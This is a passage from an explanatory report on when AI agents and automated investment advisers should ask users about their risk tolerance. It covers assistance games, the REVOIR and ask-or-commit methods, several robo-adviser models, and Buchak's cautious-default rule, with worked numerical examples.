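The best solution requires both players to follow an agreed plan, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program the human. Designers usually use a fixed model of the user instead, which gives the probability of each thing she might do or type for every goal and situation. The game then becomes a planning problem for the agent alone, which can observe everything except θ. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, call this an assistance POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process). Asking a question is an action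 like any other in this problem. It brings no reward by itself, but the answer can improve what the agent does next.

The agent's conclusions depend heavily on its model of the user. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that the agent's belief depends on the user's whole pattern of behaviour, not only on the action it saw. Suppose the agent from the coin-flip example starts with a 20% chance that its user is cautious, and she asks for "the cheapest" option without mentioning risk. If the agent thinks 80% of tolerant users and 40% of cautious ones would write this, the chance drops to 11%. If it thinks only 5% of cautious users would, the chance drops to 1.5%, and the value of a perfect answer falls from $20 to $1.54. An agent that wrongly expects cautious users to mention risk will therefore rarely ask them about it.

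In simulations with 500 randomly chosen goals, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how rational the robot expected the person to be. The robot learned most when it expected her to choose well but not perfectly. It learned nothing when it expected random behaviour, and when it expected perfect behaviour, it couldn't distinguish between the many goals that led to the same best action.

Solving the full game takes a lot of computation. A joint plan has to specify what the user would do under every possible goal, so with ten goals and five possible actions there are nearly ten million combinations at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the user already knows the goal to reduce the work by an exponential factor. The method also allows for users who aren't perfectly rational.

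### How REVOIR chooses

Even with such shortcuts, an agent can't plan for everything a person might type. REVOIR, a method that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues developed for agents built on language models, looks only one question ahead. For answering ambiguous questions, it works like this:

1. **Form hypotheses.** A language model writes five descriptions of what the user might want. It scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and the scores, scaled to add up to one, become the agent's belief.
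2. **Value acting now.** The model drafts a response and scores it against each hypothesis. The average, weighted by the belief, is the expected reward.
3. **Value asking.** The model drafts five questions. For each question, it plays a user with each of the five intents in turn and answers. REVOIR updates its belief after every simulated answer, drafts a new response and scores that.
4. **Subtract the cost.** Messages are free up to a word limit, such as 100 words for the agent and 50 for the user. Beyond that the cost rises steadily, and at twice the limit it equals the value of a perfect response.
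5. **Choose.** If the best question is worth more than acting, the agent asks it and starts again with the reply. Otherwise it acts.

### Acting first and letting the user object

When the user can correct a response, acting also produces information. REVOIR adds the expected value of a second attempt to the value of acting and subtracts the effort of writing the correction.

The coin-flip example shows when this works better than asking first. Suppose the agent places the risky order today, tells the user, and can switch to the safe order for free until tomorrow. A tolerant user does nothing and gets $100. A cautious user spends $5 of effort objecting and gets the safe $60. This is worth $91 on average, compared with $87 for asking beforehand, because asking makes every user spend $5 of effort on an answer.

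However, the cautious user has to notice the message. If she misses it, she keeps an option worth minus $40 to her. If she notices it with probability q, acting first is worth 72 + 19q dollars, which is more than asking only when q is above 79%. In the Anthropic test described earlier, only 13.6% of the testers refused a clearly dangerous command, so a 79% chance of noticing may be a lot to expect.

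REVOIR would not account for this problem. It estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the probability of its leading hypothesis, which assumes that dissatisfied users speak up. It also averages the value of the second attempt over all the hypotheses, not just those under which the user would object. In this example, it would value acting first at $97.40 even if half of the cautious users never noticed.

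Corrections work well when mistakes are obvious and easy to undo. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game *Minecraft* without knowing which of more than 10^400 possible houses they had in mind. In one case, it built the walls too high, but when the player broke one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. With simulated players, the assistant cut building actions per player from about 200 to 158, while the share of the house that was finished rose from 71% to 80%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions. Laidlaw and colleagues trained another assistant with a more common method, but it didn't help the simulated players. The researchers think its early guesses were mostly wrong, so it learned to place few or no blocks.

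A wall that is too high looks wrong immediately, but a non-refundable ticket looks fine unless the meeting moves, so the traveller usually has no reason to complain, whatever her γ is. The assistant in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) has a similar difficulty, because it sees the reward for what it did but can't work out what another action would have earned. For corrections to reveal a risk attitude, the agent has to describe the risk when it reports what it has done. If it reports buying a $900 ticket, it would also need to say that changing the date would cost another $900 and that she can still switch today.

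### What the tests of REVOIR found

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several remakes. A language model played the user and another scored the answers from 0 to 1. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, an agent that answered immediately scored 0.49, and one that already had the right answer and rephrased it scored 0.62. REVOIR scored 0.54 when it asked about two questions per conversation and 0.55 when it asked more than five. A version that chose questions by information gain asked up to nine but never scored above 0.54. The highest score, 0.56, came from an agent that took a majority vote among 20 attempts at each step, which used more than three times as much computation as REVOIR's most compute-intensive setting.

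REVOIR asked fewer questions when the simulated user could correct an answer. At one of the higher word limits, questions fell from 5.2 to 2.4, and questions and corrections together came to 3.6. But at the lowest limit, the combined total rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested agents that reason in text before each step but don't calculate the value of a question. These agents asked less at higher reasoning-effort settings. With GPT-5.4-mini, they hardly asked for clarification at any setting above "low", and two other small models showed similar trends. The researchers suggest that the agents use the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to consider whether to ask.

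With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answering immediately beat every method that asked questions, because the model listed the actors from several versions of the film and the scoring didn't penalise long answers. An agent with one trip to book can't hedge like this by buying both tickets, and describing both so the traveller can pick is a way of asking.

The other test involved household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone with hidden preferences like "use non-dairy milk". REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences for types of user it had examples of, and 56.0% for new types. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR's figures fell to 51.5% and 49.5%, so the examples account for about half of its lead. Even without them, it did about as well as an agent that always asked, with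 an eleventh of the questions.

Better timing probably doesn't explain all of the improvement in satisfaction. The researchers penalized each question by only 0.05 percentage points of satisfaction, and an agent that always asks should have had at least as much information as REVOIR. With the examples, REVOIR still scored about six points higher, which suggests that it made better use of the answers.

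### Ask or commit

Dong and colleagues tested the simpler rule described earlier, which compares the value of information with the query cost, on four tasks:

- guessing one of 100 animals, with a correct answer worth 1
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases, based on records of real conversations between doctors and patients, with a correct answer worth 10
- predicting which of three flights someone would choose, after seeing five earlier choices
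- buying a product online from an incomplete description

They compared the rule with agents that never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, decided for themselves when to stop, or stopped at a set level of confidence. They tuned the number of questions and the confidence level for each task. By their count, which treated small deficits as matches, the rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. For instance, on the combined guessing games with GPT-4.1, when the penalty for asking was lowest, the rule scored 14.14 out of a possible 20, while always using the full allowance of questions scored 14.40.

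The benefit was clearer in the flight task. With the lowest penalty for asking, the GPT-4.1 agent earned an average reward of 0.36 while asking 1.5 questions per user. An agent that asked a fixed number of questions needed four to match that reward, and one that asked none earned 0.17.

Dong and colleagues call their method risk-sensitive, but by risk they mean how serious a mistake would be, not how the user feels about uncertainty. In one animal game, their method stopped after about eight questions with the right answer, while an agent that waited for 90% confidence asked 17. In one medical game, the 90% agent stopped after nine questions with the wrong disease, while their method asked 13 and found the right one.

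The rule did worse than the alternatives when the penalty for asking was high. In the guessing games with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 1.38 at a penalty of 0.10 per question, compared with 2.28 for the best alternative. At a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. An agent with accurate beliefs shouldn't lose on average by following this rule, since it asks only when it expects a gain, so the models probably overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues found that the models' stated probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals.

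### How much do tests without real users show?

Both studies relied on simulated users or recorded data. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their simulated user's judgements with those of people who read the conversations. The simulated user and the readers agreed on whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases, but the readers accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, so real users might make fewer corrections than the simulated one. REVOIR remained effective when the simulated user gave replies such as "Just go with your best guess" a fifth of the time.

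In the robotics study *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023), 22 people supervised a simulated car that asked a question only when the question's expected value passed a threshold. In one situation, the car was behind a slower vehicle and was uncertain whether its driver was aggressive or cautious. The right move depended on this, so the car asked whether to slow down or overtake.

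The car asked 8.2 questions on average, and its speed differed from what people wanted by 7.9%. A car that asked whenever it was uncertain averaged 10.3 questions, and its speed was off by 14.7%. People also agreed more strongly that the first car asked at important moments. The preferences concerned speed and lanes in a simulation where nobody could be hurt, so they are only loosely related to risk tolerance. The researchers chose the threshold to produce a suitable number of questions, without measuring how much a question burdened the driver.

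### The trouble with looking one question ahead

As an earlier example showed, an agent that looks only one question ahead, like REVOIR or the rule from Dong and colleagues, can stop asking too soon. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in agents that must incur a penalty to find out how good their choices were.

They propose estimating how many observations in a row it would take to change the agent's choice. The agent pays for observations if their total cost would be less than some multiple of the loss it expects from acting now. When the agent in the coin-flip example is 95% sure that its user is tolerant, two "cautious" answers would change its choice, and the expected loss from acting now is $5. With a multiple of one, it would start asking at any cost below $2.50 per question. That limit is too high, because the two questions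 together are worth only $1.68. The agent needs the second one just 23% of the time, so starting is worthwhile up to about $1.37 per question. An agent that looked only one question ahead would never start, so that rule errs in the opposite direction.

Krueger and colleagues also show that when an agent faces the same choice many times, it should ask all its questions at the beginning. If a question isn't worth asking now, it won't be worth asking later, because the agent will know no more and the answer will improve fewer choices. A booking agent should therefore ask about risk before the first of many similar trips, and later only if the stakes rise or the user's circumstances change.

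### Can a reward express a risk attitude?

In REVOIR, the user's goal determines a reward for the final outcome. This reward can represent risk aversion as the standard theory does, through the curvature of a utility function. If the hidden goal θ includes the traveller's γ, and the reward is her utility for the money she has left, an agent that maximises expected reward also maximises her expected utility.

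Some people may dislike spread itself, whatever a dollar is worth to them. Compare two users:

- Ana's utility is the square root of the money she ends up with.
- Ben values every dollar equally but gives extra weight to bad outcomes. He values a gamble at its worst outcome, plus the gap between the two outcomes times the square of the chance of the better one.

For a 50% chance of $1,600 and otherwise nothing, both have a certainty equivalent of $400. In fact, they agree about every gamble of this all-or-nothing kind, because with a chance p of winning x dollars, both formulas come to p²x. They disagree when the worse outcome is more than zero:

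| Coin flip between | Average | Worth to Ana | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 and $1,600 | $800 | $400 | $400 |
| $400 and $900 | $650 | $625 | $525 |
| $10,000 and $10,500 | $10,250 | $10,248 | $10,125 |

Ana almost stops caring about a $500 gap once she has $10,000. Ben gives up $125 to avoid it however much he has.

No reward on outcomes alone can represent Ben's preferences. His all-or-nothing choices fit only a reward proportional to the square root of the money, the same as Ana's, but that reward gives the wrong value for his other two gambles. An agent could ask him a thousand all-or-nothing questions without discovering the error. If it then had to choose between a certain $575 and a coin flip between $400 and $900, it would take the coin flip, which is worth $50 less to Ben.

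How often this matters depends on how many people resemble Ben. The evidence described earlier suggests that one coefficient per person, and therefore a reward like Ana's, may be adequate for most decisions in which no option has a guaranteed outcome.

The reward in the original game can also depend on actions, so a designer could accommodate Ben by subtracting $125 whenever he takes a coin flip whose outcomes differ by $500. This works for a single choice but can fail for a series. If he bets on heads and then makes the same bet on tails, the bets cancel out and leave him no risk, but the two deductions still total $250. A designer could instead count his experience, such as a week of worrying about the meeting, as part of the outcome. The agent would then need to learn how much he minds each kind of worry, as well as what he thinks of the ticket.

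The most direct solution is for the agent to work out all the possible results of a plan, with their probabilities, and value the whole gamble as Ben would. This makes planning harder because standard methods value a plan by averaging the values of what could happen next, and Ben doesn't value gambles that way.

### Why the agent is neutral about its own uncertainty

Even an agent that represents each possible user correctly has to combine them to choose an action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once the robot has no more chances to learn, it should maximise reward averaged over its belief about the user. In the office-supplies example, a robot that has only narrowed θ to between 0 and 1/3 acts as though θ were 1/6.

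This works because the reward there is proportional to θ. An agent can't average γ in the same way. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the traveller's γ is 0 and a 25% chance that it is 2. At the average γ of 0.5, the non-refundable fare is better by $12. But the average certainty equivalent of that fare is about $835, which is less than the $850 the refundable fare leaves her.

An agent that averages correctly is still neutral toward uncertainty about its user. As with the plain average discussed earlier, it would value the risky option in the coin-flip example the same as one worth exactly $72 to everybody. This is true however risk-averse its possible users are, because their risk aversion applies to the coin flip and not to the agent's uncertainty about them. A designer who wants the agent to be cautious about that uncertainty has to add the caution separately, for instance with the function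 v that Balter and Schweizer apply before averaging.

### What a REVOIR-style agent would need

A designer using REVOIR for the flight to Washington would have to make sure its hypotheses differ in risk attitude. If all five were about dates, airlines and seats, every simulated traveller would answer a question about risk the same way, and the question would seem worthless. One hypothesis might describe a traveller who can absorb the cost of a second ticket, and another a traveller who would have $200 left for her hotel and meals. The model would also have to score the non-refundable fare as a gamble with a one-in-five chance of buying again, not as a trip that goes as planned.

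The simulated answers would also have to include realistic mistakes. Suppose, as before, that the traveller's γ is equally likely to be 0, 0.5, 1 or 2. If she always answers correctly, asking whether she would pay $250 more is worth $20.50. If she is right only 80% of the time, asking is worth nothing, because the refundable fare remains the better choice even after a "no". REVOIR's simulated users answer according to the intent the model gives them, so the agent would tend to overvalue the question. The inattentive users in the tests don't cover this case, because they gave no useful answer rather than a wrong one.

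## What do models of automated investment advisers recommend?

A robo-adviser is a program that chooses and manages investments for a client. Economists who model these programs assume that the client's risk aversion is unknown and that asking about it has a drawback. The clients in these models often misreport what they want, unlike the simulated users in the REVOIR tests. Three of the models lead to different recommendations on how often to ask, largely because they are based on different assumptions about the kinds of mistakes clients make.

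### Ask a few times, then act alone

In the model by Alsabah and colleagues, the adviser each month either picks a mix of stocks and a safe asset itself or asks the client to pick one. If it asks, it invests her money the way she chose, and she incurs a penalty κ for the time she spent deciding. The market is always in one of three states, with low, medium or high volatility. The adviser knows how stocks behave in each state but not how risk-averse the client is, and her risk aversion may also differ between states.

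The client's choice reveals a coefficient, because a more cautious client puts less in stocks. In the medium state, stocks earn 0.675 percentage points a month more than the safe asset, with a monthly volatility of 4%. A client who puts 40% in stocks in that state has a coefficient of about 5.3. The paper leaves out the one-half in the penalty for variance, so her γ on the scale used earlier would be about 10.5. Her choices are inconsistent because each time she acts on a random coefficient within 3 points of her true one, which lies between 2.2 and 8.3.

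The adviser follows a simple algorithm:

1. Fix a number of questions, C, for each market state.
2. If the present state has had fewer than C questions, ask the client to pick a portfolio and work out the coefficient it implies.
3. Average the coefficients from that state.
4. After C questions, choose the best portfolio for the average, and don't ask again in that state.

Alsabah and colleagues estimate κ from American data. They assume that the client spends an hour a month on the decision, and they value that hour at $29.51, based on the median household income of $61,372. The robo-adviser Betterment managed $15 billion for 400,000 customers, an average of $37,500 each. Dividing $29.51 by $37,500 gives a κ of 0.08% of the account. The same hour would cost someone with $375,000 only 0.008%, so it makes sense to ask richer clients more questions.

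### How many questions are enough?

The adviser doesn't look for the exact coefficient, only for the nearest value on a grid. The paper proves that this takes at most the following number of questions in each market state:

- 1 + 4σ² / (δξ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the client's mistakes, ξ is the step between neighbouring values on the grid, and δ is the acceptable chance of picking the wrong value. Averaging n answers divides the variance by n, and the adviser picks the wrong value only if the average is off by more than half a step. Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance of that to 4σ² / (nξ²), whatever the distribution of the mistakes.

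The mistakes in the model have a variance of about 3.1, and the grid has steps of 0.1. For a 10% chance of failure, the formula gives about 12,400 questions, which would take the client more than 1,000 years to answer at one a month. Steps of 2 with the same variance would cut the number to 32.

In simulations, an adviser that asked five questions per state did almost as well within two years as one that knew the client's risk aversion from the start. Alsabah and colleagues explain the gap between five questions and the number their formula gives by saying that the formula covers the worst case. That is only part of the reason, because even if the errors in the average followed a bell curve, finding the right value nine times out of ten would take about 3,400 answers. Five questions are also enough because the client doesn't need that much precision. After five answers, the average is typically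 off by about 0.8. For a client with a risk-aversion coefficient of 5.2 and $37,500 to invest, an error of that size in the medium state costs about $11 to $20 a year.

The same assumptions give a rough idea of the best number of questions. Over ten years, the market spends about 60 months in the medium state. This client's losses in those months would be:

| Questions asked | Her time and her own mistakes while choosing | Loss from the adviser's remaining error | Total |
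|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $41 | $702 | $743 |
| 2 | $83 | $270 | $353 |
| 4 | $166 | $105 | $271 |
| 5 | $207 | $79 | $286 |
| 10 | $414 | $33 | $447 |
| 60 (she always chooses) | $2,484 | none | $2,484 |

Four questions are best, but five are nearly as good. If choosing took her a minute instead of an hour, the best number would rise only to six, because in this model every question also lets her inconsistency affect a month's investment. An adviser could avoid this by investing according to the average of all her answers so far.

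The last row shows why the adviser beats an investor who acts alone. In the simulations, the adviser did better even when the investor made no mistakes, because she still spent an hour a month on the decision. It also did better when her time cost nothing, because averaging removed most of her mistakes. In the example, a client whose time is free would lose about $713 by always choosing for herself and about $139 with an adviser that asks five times.

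These results depend on the client being right on average, since averaging can't remove a consistent bias. Alsabah and colleagues note that their analysis extends to clients with such a bias, but an adviser could correct for the bias only if its size were known. The algorithm also can't detect that a client has changed, because once it stops asking, it never asks again.

Dutch pension research supports the idea that a rough estimate of risk tolerance is enough. Netspar's *The impact of uncertainty in risk preferences and risk capacities on lifecycle investment* finds that strategies designed to work under slightly different preferences come close to the best result for each individual. It suggests that limits on borrowing or built-in disability insurance may improve people's welfare much more than "the illusion of a perfect match".

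### Ask again, but not every month

Capponi and colleagues start from a client whose risk aversion keeps changing. It is the product of three factors:

- **Age.** This factor can rise predictably over time.
- **Personal circumstances.** In their main example, there is a 5% chance each month of a change, such as a new job. A typical change multiplies her risk aversion by about 1.5 or 0.4.
- **The economy.** She is more cautious in recessions.

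The adviser can follow the client's age and the economy without talking to her, but it learns about her circumstances only when they are in contact. That would be a reason to ask all the time, except that recent returns affect her answers:

- Reported risk aversion = true risk aversion × exp(−β × average monthly surprise in returns since the last contact)

The surprise is the difference between the actual and the expected return, and β measures how strongly the client reacts to it. Suppose β is 4, her true γ is 4, and stocks do 10 percentage points worse than expected in one month. If the adviser asks her every month, she will report a γ of about 6.0. If it asks every four months and the other three months are normal, the shock is averaged over four months and she will report about 4.4. Bad surprises distort her answer more than good ones, since a month 10 points better than expected would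 lower it only to about 2.7.

The adviser therefore has to balance stale answers against moody ones. If it asks every φ months, the average error in its estimate is approximately:

- √(2/π) × [(1 − q) × βσ/√φ + q × √(β²σ²/φ + s²)]

In this formula, σ is the monthly volatility of stocks, s is the size of a typical personal change on a logarithmic scale, and q is the chance that a change has happened since the last contact. That chance is p(φ − 1)/2 for an average month, where p is the monthly chance of a change. The first term is the error from mood alone. The second applies when the adviser has also missed a change. With β = 4, a yearly volatility of 20%, p = 5% and s = 0.64, the formula gives:

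| Months between contacts | Chance of a missed change | Error from mood alone | Total average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 13% | 14% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 9% | 12% |
| 6 | 12.5% | 8% | 13% |
| 12 | 27.5% | 5% | 18% |

The best share in stocks is roughly proportional to the client's risk tolerance, 1/γ, so if she should hold 50% in stocks, a 12% error in her risk tolerance changes that share by about 6 percentage points. Contact every four months is best for this client, and yearly contact is about as bad as monthly contact. The adviser should contact a client whose answers are half as sensitive to returns every two or three months. If returns didn't affect her answers at all, constant contact would be best. If her circumstances never changed, the adviser should ask only at the beginning.

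Some companies already discourage clients from changing their risk score often. Capponi and colleagues quote a rule at Wealthfront, another robo-adviser, that limits clients to one change a month. The company encourages anyone who attempts more than three changes in a year to find another investment manager.

The four-month result depends on the model's assumption that the mood of a client asked after four months reflects the average return over the whole period. If her mood reflected only the latest month's return, waiting would not reduce the bias, and monthly contact would be best. The value of β is also illustrative, not measured from real clients.

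### Why more asking can hurt

*Robo-advising: Optimal investment with mismeasured and unstable risk preferences*, by Keffert (2024), models an adviser that measures a client's changing risk aversion with error. The client is willing to interact only a limited amount. Noisier measurements leave her worse off, and when they are very noisy, frequent contact can add to her losses. The adviser has to choose between recent measurements that are less accurate and older ones that are more accurate. Averaging several measurements produces more personalised advice.

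The portfolio formula from earlier shows how much averaging can help. Suppose a client's γ is 4, but the adviser measures it as 2 half the time and 8 the other half. With a premium of 6% and a volatility of 20%, she loses about 0.70% a year on average. If the adviser averages two independent measurements, the loss drops to about 0.37%. Without averaging, each new measurement could also move her share in stocks between 75% and 19%, and she would pay trading costs and perhaps taxes each time it moved.

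The models disagree partly because they use new answers differently. The adviser in Alsabah and colleagues averages the client's answers, so each one improves the estimate. The adviser in Capponi and colleagues replaces the old answer with each new one, so a single bad month can wipe out the information from earlier answers. If this second adviser asked every month and took the geometric mean of the last four answers, the client's mood would have exactly the same effect as if it had asked once after four months. The adviser would also be about as slow to detect a change in her life. Monthly questions therefore need not make the estimate worse, but they take four times as much of her time.

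Together, the models suggest asking several questions early, checking occasionally for changes, and combining each new answer with the old ones unless the client's circumstances have clearly changed. The same applies to an agent that books travel. If an airline cancelled a traveller's flight yesterday, she may say today that she always wants refundable fares. The agent can follow that for her current trip, but it shouldn't replace two years of earlier answers with this one.

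The models also differ on what happens when the client gets in touch first. Keffert finds that allowing for this makes the advice more personalised. Capponi and colleagues expect that contact prompted by the market will mostly follow extreme returns, when the client's answers are least reliable. Both could be right, because a client who calls about a new baby gives the adviser different information from one who calls about a crash. The adviser could ask the client what has changed.

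### Rating one portfolio at a time

*PreFER* (Wang and Wong, 2026) presents a newer model in which each question is easier to answer, because the client never has to state a coefficient or compare a menu of portfolios. The adviser describes one investment, for example by its possible gains and losses and their probabilities. The client rates how well it suits her and says whether it is too cautious or too aggressive. The adviser then revises its estimate and proposes another investment, and they continue until she is satisfied.

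With error-free ratings, one score and its direction are enough to identify a client's risk aversion, because the model specifies exactly how scores fall as a proposal moves away from what she wants. A real adviser would have to estimate that relationship. With noisy ratings, Wang and Wong prove that the chance of reaching an acceptable proposal approaches 100% as the number of rounds grows. This result gives little information about the first few rounds, and a real client may lose patience before she gets an acceptable proposal.

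### Does correcting an answer override the client?

All of these advisers sometimes act on something other than the client's latest answer. The objection that this replaces her judgement with the program's is weak when the adviser is only averaging out random slips, since she would presumably want that. It is also weak when her answer depends on something she wouldn't consider relevant.

One example is the order in which a questionnaire lists the answers. *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs* (2026) reports a survey of about 3,000 affluent American investors, in which the order affected answers about preferences, goals and expectations, but not about age or gender. In a pre-registered trial with 10,000 investors at a Chinese robo-adviser, the order affected both risk scores and investment decisions. Asking again with the answers in the same order wouldn't remove this error, but an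 adviser could vary the order.

Recessions are a harder case. Capponi and colleagues point out that investors tend to become more cautious in recessions, just when stocks offer a better reward for their risk. In the historical averages they use, stocks beat the safe asset by 6.6 percentage points a year when the economy is growing and by 13.7 points in recessions, while volatility rises only from 15.5% to 17.3%. They simulated ten years of investing for a client who holds 60% in stocks during periods of growth:

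| Share in stocks during recessions | Average yearly return | Average gain over ten years | Ten-year loss in the worst 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% (following her caution) | 5.3% | 74% | at least 11.7% |
| 60% (no change) | 6.1% | 88% | at least 11.8% |
| 78% (buying more) | 6.8% | 104% | at least 13.4% |

Staying at 60% earns more than cutting back to 42%, with almost no increase in the worst losses. Capponi and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed mix as a middle ground between following the client's wishes and opposing them. They also note that recessions are hard to detect as they happen, which is a reason not to buy more.

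But higher returns don't prove that the client is better off. In their model, her extra caution in a recession is part of her true risk aversion, separate from the mood that distorts her answers. She may have good reasons for it, since a recession is also when she is most likely to lose her job and need her savings. An adviser that keeps her at 60% against her wishes is then overriding a real preference rather than correcting a mistake.

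The one-period portfolio formula gives a rough idea of the stakes. A client for whom 60% in stocks is best during growth has a risk aversion (γ) of about 4.6. If 42% is best for her in a recession, her γ must have risen to about 10.9. If that rise is real, keeping her at 60% costs her about 0.5% a year while the recession lasts. If her γ is still 4.6 and she is only frightened, keeping her at 60% instead of 42% gains her about 1.2% a year. On these numbers, the adviser should stay at 60% if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that her caution is a passing mood. But the calculation relies on stocks really paying twice as much in recessions, and it counts only her investments, not the value to her of deciding for herself.

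Capponi and colleagues suggest that the adviser show the client figures like those in the table and encourage her to keep the same mix. She can then say whether she still wants to cut back. In the United States, robo-advisers have a legal duty to act in their clients' best interest, but that duty doesn't determine whether a client's fear in a recession is a mistake.

Explaining a correction also has a practical benefit. Research cited by Capponi and colleagues found that people lose confidence in a program more quickly than in a human adviser after seeing both make the same mistake. If a client wants to sell but her adviser holds on while the market falls further, she might close her account near the bottom. *Risk Preference Elicitation and Financial Advice Taking* (Streich, 2023) compared several ways of measuring risk preferences and found that people's willingness to delegate to an advisory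 tool depended strongly on whether they thought the risk profile it suggested was suitable for them. Even an accurate correction may therefore not help a client who thinks it doesn't fit her.

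## What should the agent assume when it has not asked?

The advisers in these models all consult the client at some point, but an AI agent may have to act for someone who has never answered a question about risk. The stakes may be too small to justify asking, or the user may be asleep when a fare is about to expire. The agent then needs a risk attitude both to choose between the options and to decide whether to ask. Asking is also a gamble, because an answer can improve the agent's choice or mislead it.

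### Comparing defaults

Suppose an agent manages $100,000 for each of many users, with the same 6% premium and 20% volatility as before. Surveys show that 70% of them have a γ of 2, 20% have a γ of 4 and 10% have a γ of 8, but the agent can't tell which user is which. Each default would cost the users this much a year:

| Default attitude | γ assumed | Share in stocks | Loss if γ is 2 | Loss if γ is 4 | Loss if γ is 8 | Average loss |
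|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk neutrality, without borrowing | 0 | 100% | $250 | $3,125 | $10,563 | $1,856 |
| Most common attitude | 2 | 75% | none | $1,125 | $5,063 | $731 |
| Smallest average loss | 3 | 50% | $250 | $125 | $1,563 | $356 |
| Smallest worst loss | 4 | 37.5% | $563 | none | $563 | $450 |
| Most cautious attitude | 8 | 18.75% | $1,266 | $281 | none | $942 |

Assuming the most common attitude is exactly right for 70% of the users, but it costs the most cautious ones $5,063 each. Its average loss is larger than that from assuming a γ of 3, even though nobody in the group has that γ. In this model, the certainty-equivalent return falls in a straight line as γ rises, so assuming the average γ gives the smallest average loss. Assuming the average doesn't work for every choice, as the flight to Washington showed.

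An agent without a trustworthy survey can still find the default that minimizes the largest loss any user could face, because this depends only on the most and least cautious users it might have. In the portfolio model, that default is the geometric mean of those two users' risk-aversion coefficients, √(2 × 8) = 4. Users at both extremes then lose $563, and everyone in between loses less.

The difficulty is deciding which users to count as possible. If one user in a million might have a γ of 32, the default rises to 8. The 70% of users with a γ of 2 would then each lose $1,266 a year to protect a user the agent will probably never serve.

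### Buchak's rule

The philosopher Lara Buchak (2017) defends a cautious default in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*. She imagines an acquaintance with a painful shoulder, who is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly relieve a pulled muscle. Either choice would seem reasonable for your own shoulder, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for the acquaintance if you don't know which risks he would take.

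Her general rule, the Risk Principle, is to assume that the other person has "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason" unless you know that his attitude is different, in which case you use his.

Buchak means something more specific than a high γ. In her theory, a gamble's value is the value of its worst outcome plus each successive improvement weighted by r(p), where p is the chance of getting at least that improvement. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person gives extra weight to bad outcomes, as Ben did in the earlier example.

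In the shoulder example, suppose relief is worth 10, mild pain 6, moderate pain 4 and intense pain 0, and let s be the chance of a spasm. Heat is then worth 10 × r(s), and ice is worth 4 + 2 × r(1 − s).

| Weight r(p) | Apply heat if the chance of a spasm is above |
|---|---|
| p | 50% |
| p² | 65% |
| p³ | 74% |

Someone who considered only the worst case would never apply heat while a pulled muscle was possible. Buchak rejects both this rule and risk neutrality, because any missed benefit needs a justification, but a bad result needs a stronger one. If heat leaves the acquaintance in intense pain, it sounds irresponsible to say that he might have had a spasm, which heat would have helped. But if he has a spasm and the ice does nothing, the risk that heat would have caused him intense pain is a decent justification for having chosen ice.

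She also denies that the majority should decide. Learning that most people prefer chocolate is a reason to buy someone chocolate ice cream, but in her view, learning that most people would take a risk isn't enough reason to take it on someone's behalf if a sizeable minority wouldn't. She adds that the typical attitude gives extra weight to the very best outcomes as well as the very worst, so an agent that copied it might buy its users lottery tickets.

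### How well does the rule suit an agent?

A designer following Buchak's rule would first have to decide which attitudes are reasonable. She says that someone who never drives for fear of an accident is unreasonable, but that there may be no precise line between reasonable and unreasonable attitudes. In the shoulder example, moving the limit from p² to p³ changes the choice whenever the chance of a spasm is between 65% and 74%.

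The rule also depends on what counts as knowing someone's attitude to risk, and Buchak leaves open whether that means their attitude in general, in that area of life, or towards the particular choice. An agent can usually only estimate how likely a user is to tolerate risk. If 95% confidence doesn't count as knowledge, the agent has to treat a user who almost certainly tolerates risk as though he were as cautious as anyone could reasonably be. Counting it as knowledge would mean using a confidence threshold, which ignores how bad each mistake would be.

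The last row of the portfolio table shows that following the rule costs the average user $942 a year, more than twice as much as the default with the smallest average loss. Buchak would probably not accept the average as the test, because it lets gains to risk-tolerant users offset harm to cautious users who never agreed to the risk. Her rule is most convincing for one-time choices where the harm is severe, as in the shoulder example, and less convincing for routine choices where too much caution also does real damage, such as decades of retirement saving.

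Buchak uses the rule in an argument that society should give more weight to the interests of worse-off people. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) objects that her approach can lead to choices that go against rational people's unanimous preferences. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects her assumption that people agreeing on a social contract should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. Both objections concern the step from one person to a whole society, which an agent booking one person's flight doesn't have to take.

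### Does risk average out over many choices?

Risk neutrality has the worst average loss in the portfolio table, but it makes more sense for small choices that an agent repeats many times. Suppose a company's agent books 100 trips like the one to Washington. Non-refundable fares would save the company $7,000 on average, with only about a 3% chance of costing more in total than refundable ones.

Ten trips aren't enough for this to work. Over ten trips, the average saving is $700, but the chance of paying more is 32%, up from 20% for a single trip. Someone who flies four times a year would take 25 years to reach 100 trips, and a traveller left with $200 for her hotel can't wait for later trips to make up the loss.

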